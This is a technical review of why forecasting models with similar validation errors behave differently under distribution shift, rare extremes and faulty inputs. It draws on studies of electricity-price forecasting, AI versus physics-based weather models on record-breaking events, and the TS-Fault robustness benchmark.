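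Even modest differences can matter to a user. When Cortesi and colleagues built share portfolios from the forecasts, two networks gave almost the same return for the risk taken (Sharpe ratios of 0.420 and 0.411), but one required trading 16.3% of the portfolio each day and the other 10.5%. So their trading costs would have been quite different. A simple linear model had a lower average error than any of the neural networks.

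Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, compared two models on more than average error. She trained both linear models to infer air temperature from different but overlapping sets of chemical and humidity sensors, then tested them on a later period. The models had similar errors in both periods, their prediction intervals were about equally reliable, and random noise in the inputs harmed them to a similar degree. But the gap between their readings changed systematically with the true temperature, so they were not interchangeable as thermometers.

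Žliobaitė concludes that the usual checks cannot establish that a learned model measures a well-defined quantity. The result is weaker evidence of a problem for forecasters, because the two models stayed about equally accurate on average in the later period even though they disagreed. The study also covers only two models and one dataset, and she chose the sensors so that the models would rely on different information.

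### Shortcut learning

Models with similar validation errors often differ because some of them have learned shortcuts, meaning they rely on an input that helps prediction during training but not in use. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) gives a formal definition for models that predict numbers. The definition divides the inputs into a core part and a spurious part, where the spurious part provides information about the outcome beyond what the core part provides in training, but not in use.

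A shortcut in this strict sense also lowers validation error, as long as the validation data resemble the training data. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between avoiding spurious inputs and keeping ordinary test error low. Choosing a model by validation error then favours the fragile one.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a problem in which every model with the best possible validation error has the same defect. Their example is a skin cancer classifier that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks could reflect things the doctors knew that were not visible in the photograph, so ignoring them would have made the classifier less accurate on its validation data. But the marks would be missing from a photograph taken before a doctor had judged the lesion.

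With underspecification, the shortcut only duplicates information the core inputs already provide. For instance, yesterday's electricity price can stand in for today's demand and wind output while those keep their usual pattern. A model that relies on yesterday's price can then have the same validation error as one that uses demand and wind directly. Details of training determine which model a developer gets, and it is often the one that uses the pattern that is simpler to learn.

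Researchers have mostly studied shortcuts in classification. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shortcut to Nowhere* that this work relies on natural groups that a developer can check separately, such as photographs of boats with and without water behind them. A forecaster's outcomes vary continuously, so there are no such ready-made groups.

### German electricity prices from 2012 to 2017

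Xue tested these ideas on six years of hourly German electricity prices (52,416 hours). From 2012 to 2014, demand and renewable output kept fairly stable seasonal proportions. The correlation between the price and the price 24 hours earlier was 0.703 in the validation data, so a forecaster could do well by relying on yesterday's price. Wind and solar output then grew by 2.94 standard deviations on Xue's measure, and the correlation fell to 0.511.

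Another relation, between price and residual load, barely changed. Residual load is demand minus wind and solar output, and power stations that burn fuel have to supply it. The price tends to rise with residual load because the extra power comes from more expensive stations. The correlation between daily changes in the two stayed between 0.76 and 0.81 throughout, so a forecaster built on this relation had a good chance of staying accurate as renewables grew.

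Xue trained 96 configurations of four common forecasting architectures on these prices, and another 96 on synthetic data in which two drivers moved together and then stopped doing so. On the synthetic data, the rank correlation between validation error and error after this shift was 0.077, so validation error was almost useless for predicting how the models would rank after it. The configurations with the lowest validation error, about 0.0375, had an error of 0.633 after the shift, while others with a validation error of 0.0446 had an error of 0.262.

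Choosing by validation error was still better than choosing at random. The average error after the shift fell from 0.760 for a single random configuration to 0.606 for the one with the lowest validation error among 16, then rose slightly to 0.633 when selecting from all 96. Selection removed the worst models but did not find the best ones. Xue's abstract makes the stronger claim that a wider search fails to improve accuracy after a shift.

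On the real prices, validation error was partly consistent with error after the shift. It separated the models that used demand and renewable output from those that used only past prices. However, one architecture, given a week of history, had a lower validation error than another but a higher error after the shift. Xue does not report a rank correlation for the real prices, so the 0.077 figure is not a finding about the German market.

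As a remedy, Xue proposes that developers state, before testing, which relation they expect to last and when to stop trusting the rest of the model. Xue's forecaster has a fixed part based on the residual load and a learned correction for other patterns in past prices. It compares current inputs with the training inputs and fades out the correction when the current inputs are too unusual. The threshold comes from the training data alone, so the comparison needs no prices from after the shift.

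The test uses the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how inputs normally vary together. For the two drivers with r = 0.98, the squared distance from the average is

(m₁² + m₂² − 2r·m₁m₂)/(1 − r²)

The squared Mahalanobis distance measures how far a case is from the historical average, accounting for correlations between the inputs. For two standardized drivers with a correlation of 0.98, it is about 1 when both drivers are at 1. When one is at 1 and the other is at −1, it is 100, although each value is ordinary on its own. If the historical cases are normally distributed, about 95% of them fall below 6, so a threshold of 6 would flag the second combination. Xue applies the same idea to four inputs calculated from demand and renewable output.

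Xue compared this forecaster with three others on the German prices. The table shows mean squared errors averaged over five seeds.

| Forecaster | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| PatchTST, a widely used neural network | 0.298 | 0.417 |
| Best of 120 candidate rules on the validation data | 0.116 | 0.210 |
| Residual-load model, correction always on | 0.142 | 0.424 |
| Residual-load model, correction subject to the test | 0.141 | 0.178 |

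The two residual-load models are a clear case of underspecification. Their errors were nearly equal before the shift, but after it one was more than twice the other. The comparison is also evidence for choosing by validation error, since the rule that scored best before the shift ranked second afterwards, far ahead of the neural network. On the synthetic data, the same method of choosing rules gave the worst result of the four.

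The study has serious limits. Xue is the sole author and designed the synthetic benchmark so that the drivers would diverge. The comparison of 96 configurations used only three seeds. Even if all 96 results were independent, a 95% interval for the rank correlation would run from about −0.13 to 0.27, which rules out a strong correlation but not a weak one.

Xue's forecaster also had an advantage because it started with the right structure, while the neural forecasters had to learn it. Xue chose that structure in 2026, when anyone could check that the relation had lasted through 2017. A developer in 2014 would have had to assume that it would last.

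The comparison also does not show how much the test contributes. The test rejected the inputs in 98.4% of cases after the shift, so the forecaster was relying almost entirely on its fixed part. A model with only the fixed part might have done just as well after the shift, but Xue does not report one. The results are stronger evidence for using a sound structural relation than for using this particular test.

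### When more data or stronger assumptions help

In the two-driver example, underspecification is largely a shortage of data. If a developer fits the weights by least squares to n independent cases with r = 0.98, the expected added error after the correlation changes to −0.75 is roughly 88/n, or about 0.49 with 179 cases and 0.009 with 10,000. Enough data of the same kind therefore solves the problem, provided that the model has the right form and the drivers are not perfectly correlated.

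The amount of data needed grows quickly as the correlation approaches 1. With r = 0.9999, the expected added error is about 17,500/n, which is still 1.75 with 10,000 cases. If the drivers were perfectly correlated, no amount of data would separate their effects. Žliobaitė draws the same distinction between quantities that even infinite data could not determine and those that the data could determine in principle but the learning process does not.

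Adding varied data helps much more than adding similar data. If the drivers had a correlation of −0.75 in just 5% of the historical cases, the flawed weights would add about 0.053 to the validation error instead of 0.01. A few weeks in which demand and wind moved in opposite directions can therefore be more useful than several ordinary years, but developers can't create such weeks.

Larger datasets have improved image classifiers, but copies of the same classifier can still differ in accuracy. D'Amour's team also tested a bigger network pretrained on 300 million images. Its average accuracy on pixelated images was 55.5%, compared with 19.7% for the smaller network, and the standard deviation between copies fell from 2.4 points to 0.8. On images with reduced contrast, however, the standard deviation was higher for the bigger network, at 1.9 points compared with 0.8.

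Stronger assumptions can resolve the ambiguity without new data. If a developer knows that the two drivers have equal weights, the model can no longer give too much weight to one and too little to the other. Any error must be the same in both weights, and an error of 0.5 in each would add 0.99 to the validation error, which is easy to detect.

The same validation data cannot confirm the assumption. If the true weights are 1.5 and 0.5, a model that constrains them to be equal will estimate both as 1. Its added error is 0.01 in the historical data and 0.875 after the shift, the same as for the flawed model earlier. Support for the assumption has to come from elsewhere, such as the rules of the electricity market or the physics of a sensor. In the thermometer example, both models' inputs included absolute and relative humidity, which together determine the air temperature. A model built on that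 physical law would have left far less room for disagreement.

Building a correct assumption into a forecaster need not make it less accurate under ordinary conditions. When D'Amour's team retrained the kidney forecaster without the time of day, it performed just as well under ordinary conditions, so it had not needed that input. Removing a shortcut that carries extra information, like the ink marks, however, raises the validation error, and a developer who chooses by that error alone will put the shortcut back.

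Averaging several models is an easier remedy, but it works only if their mistakes differ. For example, if one model's two weights are off by 0.5 and −0.5 and another's are off by −0.5 and 0.5, averaging them gives the correct weights. If all the models put too much weight on yesterday's price, their average will too.

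## Rare and extreme conditions: AI weather models and broken records

Models with nearly equal validation errors can also differ on rare events, even if the process that generates the data has not changed. Weather forecasting provides some of the best evidence on this, because researchers can score several models on millions of cases and examine record-breaking days separately. In 2026, researchers disagreed sharply about what those days show.

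Traditional weather forecasts come from physics-based models, which solve equations for how the atmosphere moves. An AI weather model is a neural network that has learned from decades of past weather how the atmosphere changes over a few hours. Forecasters run it repeatedly on its own output to predict several days ahead. The leading AI models now have lower average errors than the leading physics-based ones on many standard measures, and they need much less computing power to run.

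### Why records barely affect the average

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares three AI models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi) with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Its records come from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather from observations and a physics-based model. The AI models were also trained on ERA5.

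A temperature counted as a heat record if it exceeded the highest value from 1979 to 2017 for the same grid cell and calendar month, so an unusually mild January day could qualify. Only land outside Antarctica was included. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, about five times the number of cold records. Across 244,450 grid cells and 732 forecast times (midnight and noon UTC each day), heat records made up 0.09% of cases.

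Suppose a model's mean squared error on heat records is ten times its error on all other cases. The records would still contribute only 0.9% of its overall mean squared error. A second model that forecast every heat record perfectly and matched the first on everything else would have a root mean square error (the square root of the mean squared error) less than 0.5% lower.

### The first finding

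Over all cases in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi forecast temperature more accurately than HRES at most lead times (how far ahead a forecast is made), though Pangu-Weather did not. All three forecast wind speed more accurately than HRES at nearly all lead times. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, however, HRES had the lowest error at almost every lead time, with the largest advantage in the first few days. Forecasts for 2018 showed the same pattern.

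The AI models predicted too few records, and their forecasts were too cool for heat records and too warm for cold records. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the outcome broke the record. The physics-based model HRES underestimated heat and wind records only mildly, and its error on cold records hardly grew with the margin. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the AI models have a structural problem with extrapolation, as if their forecasts were softly capped near the most extreme value in the training data, a limit that physical equations don't have.

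The 162,751 cases are not all independent, because one heatwave can break records in thousands of neighbouring grid cells. But keeping only the largest record per cell and month did not change the result. Some of the records were also not new to GraphCast, because the version that produced the 2020 forecasts had trained on data up to 2019.

Picking cases because they turned out extreme can favour a model that predicts extremes too often. Zhang and colleagues checked for this in two ways. First, they counted false alarms as well as misses, and found that when HRES and an AI model correctly predicted the same share of records, a larger share of HRES's alarms were correct. Second, they selected cases by the forecast instead of the outcome, keeping only those in which both HRES and an operational version of GraphCast predicted a record. HRES was again more accurate, but this check had far fewer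 cases, covered only one AI model, and left out every record that GraphCast failed to predict.

### A model that had never seen a strong storm

GraphCast and HRES differ in too many ways for a comparison to show why one does worse on record-breaking events. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) changed only the training data. A gray swan is a physically possible event so rare that the training data contain no example of it.

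Researchers trained FourCastNet, an AI weather model, on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. They trained a second version from scratch without any times when air pressure somewhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals. This removed a quarter of the data, including nearly all tropical cyclones in Categories 3 to 5, the strongest classes. As a control, they trained a third version without a random quarter of the data but kept every strong storm. They trained five copies of each version from different random starting weights.

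All the versions then forecast 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. Stronger storms have lower central pressure, and the pressure in each of these storms fell below 970 hectopascals. The full version and the control forecast the storms fairly well, though somewhat too weak. The version trained without strong storms forecast pressures that barely went below 980 hectopascals. When its forecast began after a storm's pressure had already fallen below the 988-hectopascal threshold, it predicted that the storm would weaken.

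Ordinary validation would not have revealed this. All three versions had similar errors on global weather, tropical weather and storms in Categories 1 and 2. The version trained without strong storms predicted the paths of the Category 5 storms about as well as the full version did.

The reduced training data still contained plenty of pressures below 988 hectopascals, in storms outside the tropics. Those storms did not help, probably because they draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, whereas tropical cyclones draw theirs from condensing water vapour.

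Removing the strong storms from a single ocean basin did much less harm. A version trained without the strong Western Pacific storms still predicted that storms there would intensify, often to well below 970 hectopascals. It was less accurate than the full version, matching it on only 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms. The result was similar for the North Atlantic, but only about 9% of the removed cyclones came from there, so that version had lost few examples.

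The experiment covers one early AI model and one kind of weather. Within those limits, it is strong evidence because the model versions shared an architecture and training method and forecast the same storms.

### Dubai, April 2024

AI models have also forecast an event far beyond anything in the local training data. In April 2024 a storm flooded Dubai, and ERA5 shows 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, averaged over a box 100 km wide around the city. The most in the training data for that area was 33 mm. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues found in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (2026) that GraphCast and AIFS, an AI model from ECMWF, predicted a peak above 50 mm five days ahead. FuXi got the timing right, but its forecast stayed below 33 mm.

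A model could produce such a forecast by extrapolating from weaker storms in the same place, or by learning from similar storms of equal or greater strength elsewhere, which the researchers call translocation. Storms of the same type had brought up to 126 mm in 12 hours to other parts of the northern hemisphere, so GraphCast had plenty of examples to learn from.

To test whether GraphCast had learned from similar storms outside the Dubai area, the researchers trained it further on data that capped those storms' rainfall at 30 mm in 12 hours. They left Dubai's own data unchanged. GraphCast's forecast for the 2024 storm then dropped to just above 30 mm. It still predicted the winds and pressure patterns correctly, and its global accuracy on 72 test dates barely changed.

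GraphCast's original forecast had therefore depended on examples of storms elsewhere. The altered data taught the model that such storms never bring more than 30 mm, which is worse than giving it no examples of heavier rain. The experiment therefore does not quite show what the model would have done without those storms in its training data.

A forecast can also be too weak for reasons unrelated to novelty. FuXi predicted 44 mm for Dubai one day ahead, so it could exceed the local maximum. Sun and colleagues attribute its low five-day forecast mostly to the model smoothing out fine detail at longer lead times. Similarly, GraphCast predicted peaks of only 30 to 60 mm for five storms that each brought more than 90 mm, although its training data included heavier storms.

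The distinction matters for Zhang's results because the records in them are local. A temperature of 40 °C was unprecedented in Britain in July 2022 but not in Spain, and a global model's training data covers both countries. When a model makes an error on a local record, its training data may therefore still include similar values from elsewhere.

### The forecaster's dilemma

*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, June 2026) was the first detailed reply to Zhang and colleagues. The three AI models give a single number for each place and time. Training on squared error pushes GraphCast's forecasts towards the conditional mean. Training on absolute error pushes those of Pangu-Weather and FuXi towards the median, which equals the mean when the possible outcomes are spread symmetrically. Both the mean and the median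 are milder than the most extreme possible outcomes. HRES instead computes one physically possible course of the weather, which can be as extreme as real weather.

Suppose that temperature departures from the seasonal normal are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4 °C. One forecaster predicts the conditional mean, and its forecasts correlate with the outcomes at 0.92. Another makes a single physics-based run. Its forecasts vary as much as real temperatures do and correlate with the outcomes at 0.90.

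| Root mean square error | Conditional mean | Single run |
|---|---|---|
| All days | 1.57 °C | 1.79 °C |
| Days 12 °C above normal | 2.34 °C | 2.12 °C |
| Days 16 °C above normal | 2.85 °C | 2.37 °C |

The conditional-mean forecaster has more information and a lower overall error than the single run, but a higher error on the hottest days. On average, it falls short by 1.8 °C when the outcome is 12 °C above normal and by 2.5 °C when it is 16 °C above, compared with 1.2 and 1.6 °C for the single run. This resembles the pattern in Zhang's results, although neither forecaster has a cap or any trouble extrapolating. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) likewise point out in *Beyond the record* that underprediction that grows with the margin of a record is not in itself evidence of a ceiling.

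But this reversal doesn't always happen. If the single run were no better than a random draw from the outcomes the first forecaster considers possible, its correlation would be only 0.85, and its error would be larger than the first forecaster's on extreme days too. HRES is probably better than a random draw, because it starts from ECMWF's best estimate of the current atmosphere. The objection depends on this advantage, since the mildness of the conditional mean does not by itself guarantee that HRES will have the smaller error on records.

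Judging forecasters only on the days that turned out extreme encourages exaggeration, a general problem that statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. Someone who predicts record heat every day will look excellent, because nobody counts the false alarms on other days.

### Scores that count false alarms

A proper score removes the reward for exaggeration. A score is proper if forecasters get the best expected result by stating the probabilities they actually believe. For forecasts that give a probability for every possible temperature, the usual choice is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. A threshold-weighted version looks only at the part of the forecast above a chosen value t, such as the old record:

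∫ₜ^∞ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the temperature will be at most z, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the outcome y is at most z and 0 otherwise. The ordinary CRPS is the same integral taken over all temperatures. Lower scores are better.

Suppose the local record is 40 °C and many similar days each have a 20% chance of 42 °C and an 80% chance of 38 °C. A forecast that matches these probabilities has F = 0.8 between 40 °C and 42 °C. It scores 0.8² × 2 = 1.28 if the temperature reaches 42 °C and 0.2² × 2 = 0.08 if it reaches only 38 °C.

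| Forecast | Score on record days | Score on other days | Average over all days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% chance of 42 °C, 80% chance of 38 °C | 1.28 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Certain of 42 °C | 0 | 2 | 1.60 |
| Certain of 38 °C | 2 | 0 | 0.40 |

The forecaster who always predicts 42 °C gets a perfect score on record days but by far the worst score over all days, where the honest forecast does best. The conditional mean is 38.8 °C, so a model that always forecasts it never predicts a record. If users treat 38.8 °C as certain, that model gets the same scores as the forecast of 38 °C.

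To score single-number forecasts without this penalty, Biegert and colleagues converted each model's forecasts into probabilities, using the outcomes that had followed similar forecasts from the same model. If 40 °C often follows a forecast of 37 °C, for example, the converted forecast gives 40 °C a substantial probability. They then applied the threshold-weighted score to forecasts for 2020.

GraphCast scored better than HRES on every variable, type of monthly record and lead time examined. This suggests that its forecasts contained more information about records than HRES's did, even if the predicted values were too mild. The conversion would also put the conditional-mean forecaster ahead in the worked example, because its forecasts correlate more strongly with the outcomes.

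The method measures potential rather than actual performance because it fits the conversion to the same 2020 outcomes used for scoring, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. When Biegert and colleagues fitted the conversion to data from 2018 and 2019 instead, the ranking of Pangu-Weather and HRES stayed largely the same for fairly extreme values (the top or bottom 1% of the historical data).

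The parallel study of records in 2022 had more mixed results. HRES was best at short lead times but not consistently ahead after that. The AI models predicted records less often than HRES, so most of their error came from misses, while most of HRES's came from false alarms.

### AI ensembles on broken records

Newer AI models avoid the conditional-mean problem by producing an ensemble, a set of forecasts for the same moment that together give the probabilities of different outcomes. ECMWF has long run a physics-based ensemble of 50 forecasts, so researchers can compare AI ensembles with it directly.

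Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, tested two Google DeepMind models, WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast, on temperatures over land in 2022. For heat records three days ahead, the Brier score (the squared error of the forecast probability) was 24% lower for WeatherNext 2 than for ECMWF's ensemble, and 21% lower for GenCast. A statistical correction of ECMWF's ensemble, of the kind many weather services apply, improved its score by only 14%.

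Depending on lead time, 39% to 45% of heat records were hotter than every member of ECMWF's ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11% to 21% for GenCast. In London in July 2022, the temperature exceeded every member of ECMWF's ensemble in forecasts made 36 and 12 hours ahead, while the AI ensembles gave substantial probability to values near the outcome.

The corrected ECMWF ensemble missed only 9% to 16% of records, as few as the AI models did. But this count covers only days when a record occurred, and three days ahead the corrected ensemble predicted records about 1.4 times as often as they occurred. WeatherNext 2 predicted them at almost exactly the right rate. The forecaster's dilemma therefore affects ensembles too, since exaggerating records lowered the number of misses, while the exaggeration was visible in the proper score.

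Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four AI ensembles with ECMWF's in the same year, on a coarser grid. They also raised the threshold beyond the old record, in steps based on how much the monthly extreme at each location varies from year to year. At the record itself, the AI ensembles' threshold-weighted scores for heat forecasts two days ahead were 18% to 34% better than ECMWF's. At two standard deviations beyond the record, they were 55% to 62% better. The advantage shrank at longer lead times but was still 26% to 46% ten days ahead at the higher threshold.

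These large gains for extreme heat came mostly from fewer false alarms, so they don't show that the AI models forecast the worst heatwaves much better. ECMWF's ensemble predicted heat above the higher threshold about eight times as often as it occurred in ERA5. Only 28 cases in the year passed that threshold, and some probably belonged to the same event. Even with the threshold set at the record, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's gain came from cases that did not break it. On the 28 cases alone, its ordinary CRPS was 18% worse than that of ECMWF's ensemble.

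Fewer false alarms are an improvement, since people may stop acting on warnings that rarely come true. But a model that avoids false alarms may still misjudge the severity of a heatwave that does arrive. The results for cold are stronger in this respect. When cold records at least two standard deviations deep did occur, WeatherNext 2's threshold-weighted score two days ahead was about half that of ECMWF's ensemble.

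Wind records were harder for the AI models. For forecasts two days ahead, with the threshold set at the record itself, three of the four were 16% to 19% better than ECMWF's ensemble, but GenCast-mini, a small version of GenCast, was 29% worse. For forecasts ten days ahead, with the threshold two standard deviations beyond the record, WeatherNext 2 and U-Cast were slightly worse than the ensemble. Only ArchesWeatherGen was better than the ensemble at every lead time and threshold.

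### Rankings that depend on the reference data

Most grid cells have no thermometer, so researchers score forecasts against an estimate of the weather, such as ERA5 or ECMWF's operational analysis. The operational analysis provides the starting conditions for HRES and comes from a newer model with finer resolution than ERA5's. The two estimates differ little on an ordinary day, but small differences can change whether a day counts as a record. Using the same thresholds for both, Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in the operational analysis. Only 317,268 records appeared in both.

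Zhang and colleagues followed common practice and scored the AI models against ERA5 but scored HRES against the operational analysis. Van Velthoven and colleagues revisited the 2020 forecasts on their coarser grid and used the same reference for every model. In two-day forecasts of heat and cold records, all three AI models had lower errors than HRES against ERA5, but HRES had the lowest errors against the operational analysis. Both comparisons used the same forecasts and selected cases.

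Zhang and colleagues had also run a test with a common reference, the operational analysis, and HRES performed best. That reference may favour HRES, because an analysis made with ECMWF's model can contain the same errors as that model's forecasts. The finding that HRES performs better is more secure for wind, where Van Velthoven and colleagues found that it had the lower error on observed records whichever reference they used. But on wind records that both HRES and the AI models had predicted, the AI models did better against ERA5.

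The choice of reference also affects how ensembles compare. WeatherNext 2 and the operational GenCast had been trained further on the operational analysis. When Wessel and colleagues scored them against ERA5 instead, the two models lost much of their advantage and did worse than ECMWF's ensemble at some lead times. An older GenCast, trained only on ERA5, beat ECMWF's ensemble when scored against ERA5 but was the worst model when scored against the analysis.

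Wessel and colleagues also scored the forecasts against measurements from 5,778 weather stations. For heat records, WeatherNext 2's Brier scores were 10% better than those of ECMWF's ensemble three days ahead and 19% better three and a half days ahead. GenCast's were 7% and 16% better. These gains are smaller than those measured against the analysis, but they are more convincing because neither AI model had trained directly on the station data. The station data are not fully independent, though, since both ERA5 and the analysis use them. All these results come from a single year.

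### Where a cyclone goes and how strong it gets

In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026), WeatherNext 2 forecast the storm's location better than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90% of 41 tropical cyclones in 2025, and GenCast did so for 78%. Both AI models' advantage over the ensemble was larger near cyclones than across the globe, so in this case the global average understated it.

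Their peak winds were too weak, however. The conditional mean cannot explain this, because the researchers took the strongest wind in each ensemble member before averaging. The study included only storms that had reached hurricane strength, and this selection makes even a good ensemble look somewhat weak. But ECMWF's ensemble came within 10% of the reference winds on the same storms, so selection is unlikely to account for the whole difference.

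Global averages also hid a difference between two AI models. For storms from 2021 to 2023, GenCast's CRPS was only about 1% better than FourCastNet 3's across the globe, but 4% to 6% better around cyclones for most of the first nine days of the forecast. However, GenCast underestimated peak winds more than FourCastNet 3 did for roughly the first six days. The score for cyclone regions was therefore more informative than the global one, but it still combined errors in a storm's position with errors in its strength.

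AI models can forecast cyclone intensity well if their training data shows how strong the storms were. ERA5's grid is too coarse to show a cyclone's strongest winds, so models trained only on it learn from storms that are too weak. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on the usual gridded data together with records of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones. On storms from 2023 to 2025, it forecast intensity more accurately than a specialised high-resolution hurricane model run by the US government. On storms from 2023 and 2024, its average position error five days ahead was 230 km, compared with 370 km for ECMWF's ensemble.

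That success is consistent with the withheld-storm experiment, because the new model was trained on many strong storms. It also shows that a weak forecast can come from weak training data, and a validation set from the same source would have the same weakness.

### How much of the first finding survives

Zhang and colleagues' measurements matter to anyone who uses the raw output of GraphCast, Pangu-Weather or FuXi. A warning service that issues an alert only when such a forecast passes 40 °C will miss days that someone using probability forecasts would have treated as risky. The broader claim that AI models are structurally unable to forecast beyond past records is much weaker. For heat, the choice of reference data and training that favours forecasts close to the average could explain much of HRES's advantage, and AI ensembles do better than ECMWF's ensemble on proper scoring rules. Some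 of the original concern remains for wind.

The ensemble results leave open whether AI models can extrapolate to conditions unlike anything in their training data, as Wessel and colleagues acknowledge. Most of the evidence concerns local records, and a heatwave that is new to one region may resemble many in another. The withheld-storm experiment tested extrapolation more directly, and the model failed.

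That experiment and the altered-rainfall test are also the clearest evidence that an average can hide a serious weakness. In both, versions of the same model had similar global errors but forecast an extreme event very differently. However, researchers had deliberately produced the weakness in each case by changing the training data.

Among the ensembles that Wessel and colleagues tested, WeatherNext 2 had the lowest average temperature error and was also the best on heat records. But in two-day wind forecasts, ArchesWeatherGen and U-Cast had average errors almost 20% higher than ECMWF's ensemble, yet scored better on wind records. A developer who chose by average error would have rejected both models.

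## Faulty inputs and deliberate perturbations

A learned weather forecaster can receive faulty inputs even on an ordinary day. A sensor may stick at its last reading, a data link may drop several hours of data, or someone may deliberately alter the readings. The forecast then starts from wrong or incomplete information about current conditions. In a record heatwave, by contrast, the readings are usually accurate but the weather is unusual. Validation data mostly contain clean readings, so a low validation error is little evidence of how well a forecaster handles faulty ones.

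### Average and worst-case risk

To measure the damage, a tester has to state which changes to the inputs are possible. Let θ describe one change, such as when a sensor sticks and for how long, and let T_θ(X) be the inputs after that change. *TS-Fault*, the benchmark of structured faults mentioned in the first section, defines two measures for a forecaster f with loss ℓ and outcome Y:

average risk = E_θ E[ℓ(f(T_θ(X)), Y)]

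worst-case risk = max_θ E[ℓ(f(T_θ(X)), Y)]

Average risk weights each possible input change by its probability. Worst-case risk requires only the set of possible changes, and it is always at least as high as average risk. An adversary who can choose a different change for each forecast may do even more damage, because the change that is worst for the dataset as a whole may not be the worst for every case in it.

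The gap between these measures depends on how errors in different readings combine. For example, a linear forecaster might compute a weighted sum of the last 100 demand readings, with a weight of 0.03 on 50 of them and −0.01 on the other 50, so that the weights sum to 1. Each reading may be wrong by up to 1 gigawatt.

- If each reading is independently 1 gigawatt too high or too low, the errors mostly cancel, and the forecast typically moves by √(50 × 0.03² + 50 × 0.01²), or 0.22 gigawatts.
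- If a metering fault makes every reading 1 gigawatt too high, the forecast moves by 1 gigawatt.
- If an adversary raises the readings with positive weights and lowers the rest, it moves by 50 × 0.03 + 50 × 0.01, or 2 gigawatts.

If the forecaster's ordinary errors average zero, these changes add 0.05, 1 and 4 to its expected squared error. The individual readings are equally wrong in all three cases, so a developer who tests only with random noise could conclude that the forecaster is safe.

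### Noise and bias in a hurricane forecast

In *Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence Using FourCastNetv2*, Lizerbram, Stevenson and colleagues (2025) saw a similar contrast in an AI weather model. They started the model from the weather of 13 September 2018, added independent random noise to every variable at every grid point, and ran it 30 times at each noise level. With noise of up to 10% of each variable's standard deviation, the hurricane's forecast track stayed about as accurate as without noise. At 20% and above, it drifted further from the true path, though even at 50% it kept roughly the right direction.

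When the noise had a bias, the forecasts became nonsensical within a few steps. The researchers suspect that the bias shifts the inputs away from the averages the model uses to rescale them. But the comparison is unfair because they set the bias as a share of each variable's mean. The smallest bias they tried, 2%, shifts sea-level pressure by about 20 hectopascals everywhere on Earth, while noise of 10% of the standard deviation is only about 1 hectopascal. No ordinary instrument fault would shift the whole planet's pressure that much, so the test does not show what a realistic bias would do.

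The model also made the storm too weak at every noise level, including zero, so noise did not cause the weakness. When the researchers replaced the starting weather with random numbers, the model still produced smooth, coherent maps of most variables within 84 hours. A forecaster could not have told from the sea-level pressure map that the inputs were meaningless.

### Four structured faults

Real faults often have structure. A stuck sensor repeats the same wrong value for hours, and a grid's monitoring may drop out just when the grid enters an emergency. *TS-Fault* tests 21 forecasters, from a rule that repeats the last value to three time-series foundation models, on faults of this kind. Its six datasets cover electricity transformers, electricity consumption and weather. Each forecaster predicts the next 96 readings from the past 336, once with clean readings and once with a fault. *TS-Fault*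 then compares both forecasts with the same true outcome.

| Fault | What happens to the past readings | Median rise in squared error | Rank correlation between clean and faulted results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-warped shock | A brief spike or shift appears, with its timing distorted | 3.7% | 0.925 |
| Dependency fracture | Related series react to one event with the wrong delay, size or direction | 0.1% | 0.952 |
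| Regime change with gaps | Trend, seasonal pattern and noise all change, and blocks of readings go missing around the change | about 18,000% | 0.032 |
| Cascading failure | One sensor's error spreads to related series and causes further gaps | about 1,400% | 0.055 |

Each fault has five levels of severity, with 20 cases for every combination of dataset, fault and level, or 2,400 in all. The researchers place the fault in a stretch of readings that matters for the forecast, such as one near a change in trend, where it probably does more harm than it would at a random moment.

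The models ranked in almost the same order under the first two faults as on clean data, but their clean-data ranking did not predict their ranking under the other two. Those two faults produced every case in which a model's average error rose at least tenfold.

The main result, which combines all four, is a rank correlation of −0.544 between clean accuracy and robustness (p = 0.011), so the more accurate models tended to be less robust. iTransformer, a recent neural network, ranked third on clean data and last in robustness. Three older designs, TCN, LSTM and GRU, ranked 16th, 14th and 12th on clean data but took the top three places in robustness. The paper concludes that where such faults are common, choosing a model by its clean error can be worse than choosing at random.

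### Checking the headline

The −0.544 depends on measuring robustness as the median percentage rise in a model's error. This measure penalises accurate models, because the same added error is a larger percentage of a small clean error. Suppose one forecaster's squared error rises from 0.5 to 5.5 and another's from 1 to 6. Both have gained 5, and the first is more accurate both before and after. But the first counts as less robust, because its error is now 11 times its clean level, compared with 6 times for the second.

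In the benchmark's published averages for 21 models, the rank correlation between clean error and squared error under faults is +0.05, or +0.22 without the three foundation models. Dividing each model's faulted error by its clean error changes the +0.05 to −0.41, so most of the reversal comes from the division. Clean accuracy barely predicted which models would have the lowest error under these faults. That is still a problem for anyone who selects models by validation error, but it is a much weaker claim than that accurate models fail worst. With only 21 models, the 95% interval for the +0.05 correlation runs from about −0.4 to +0.5, so the data are also compatible with a moderate relation in either direction.

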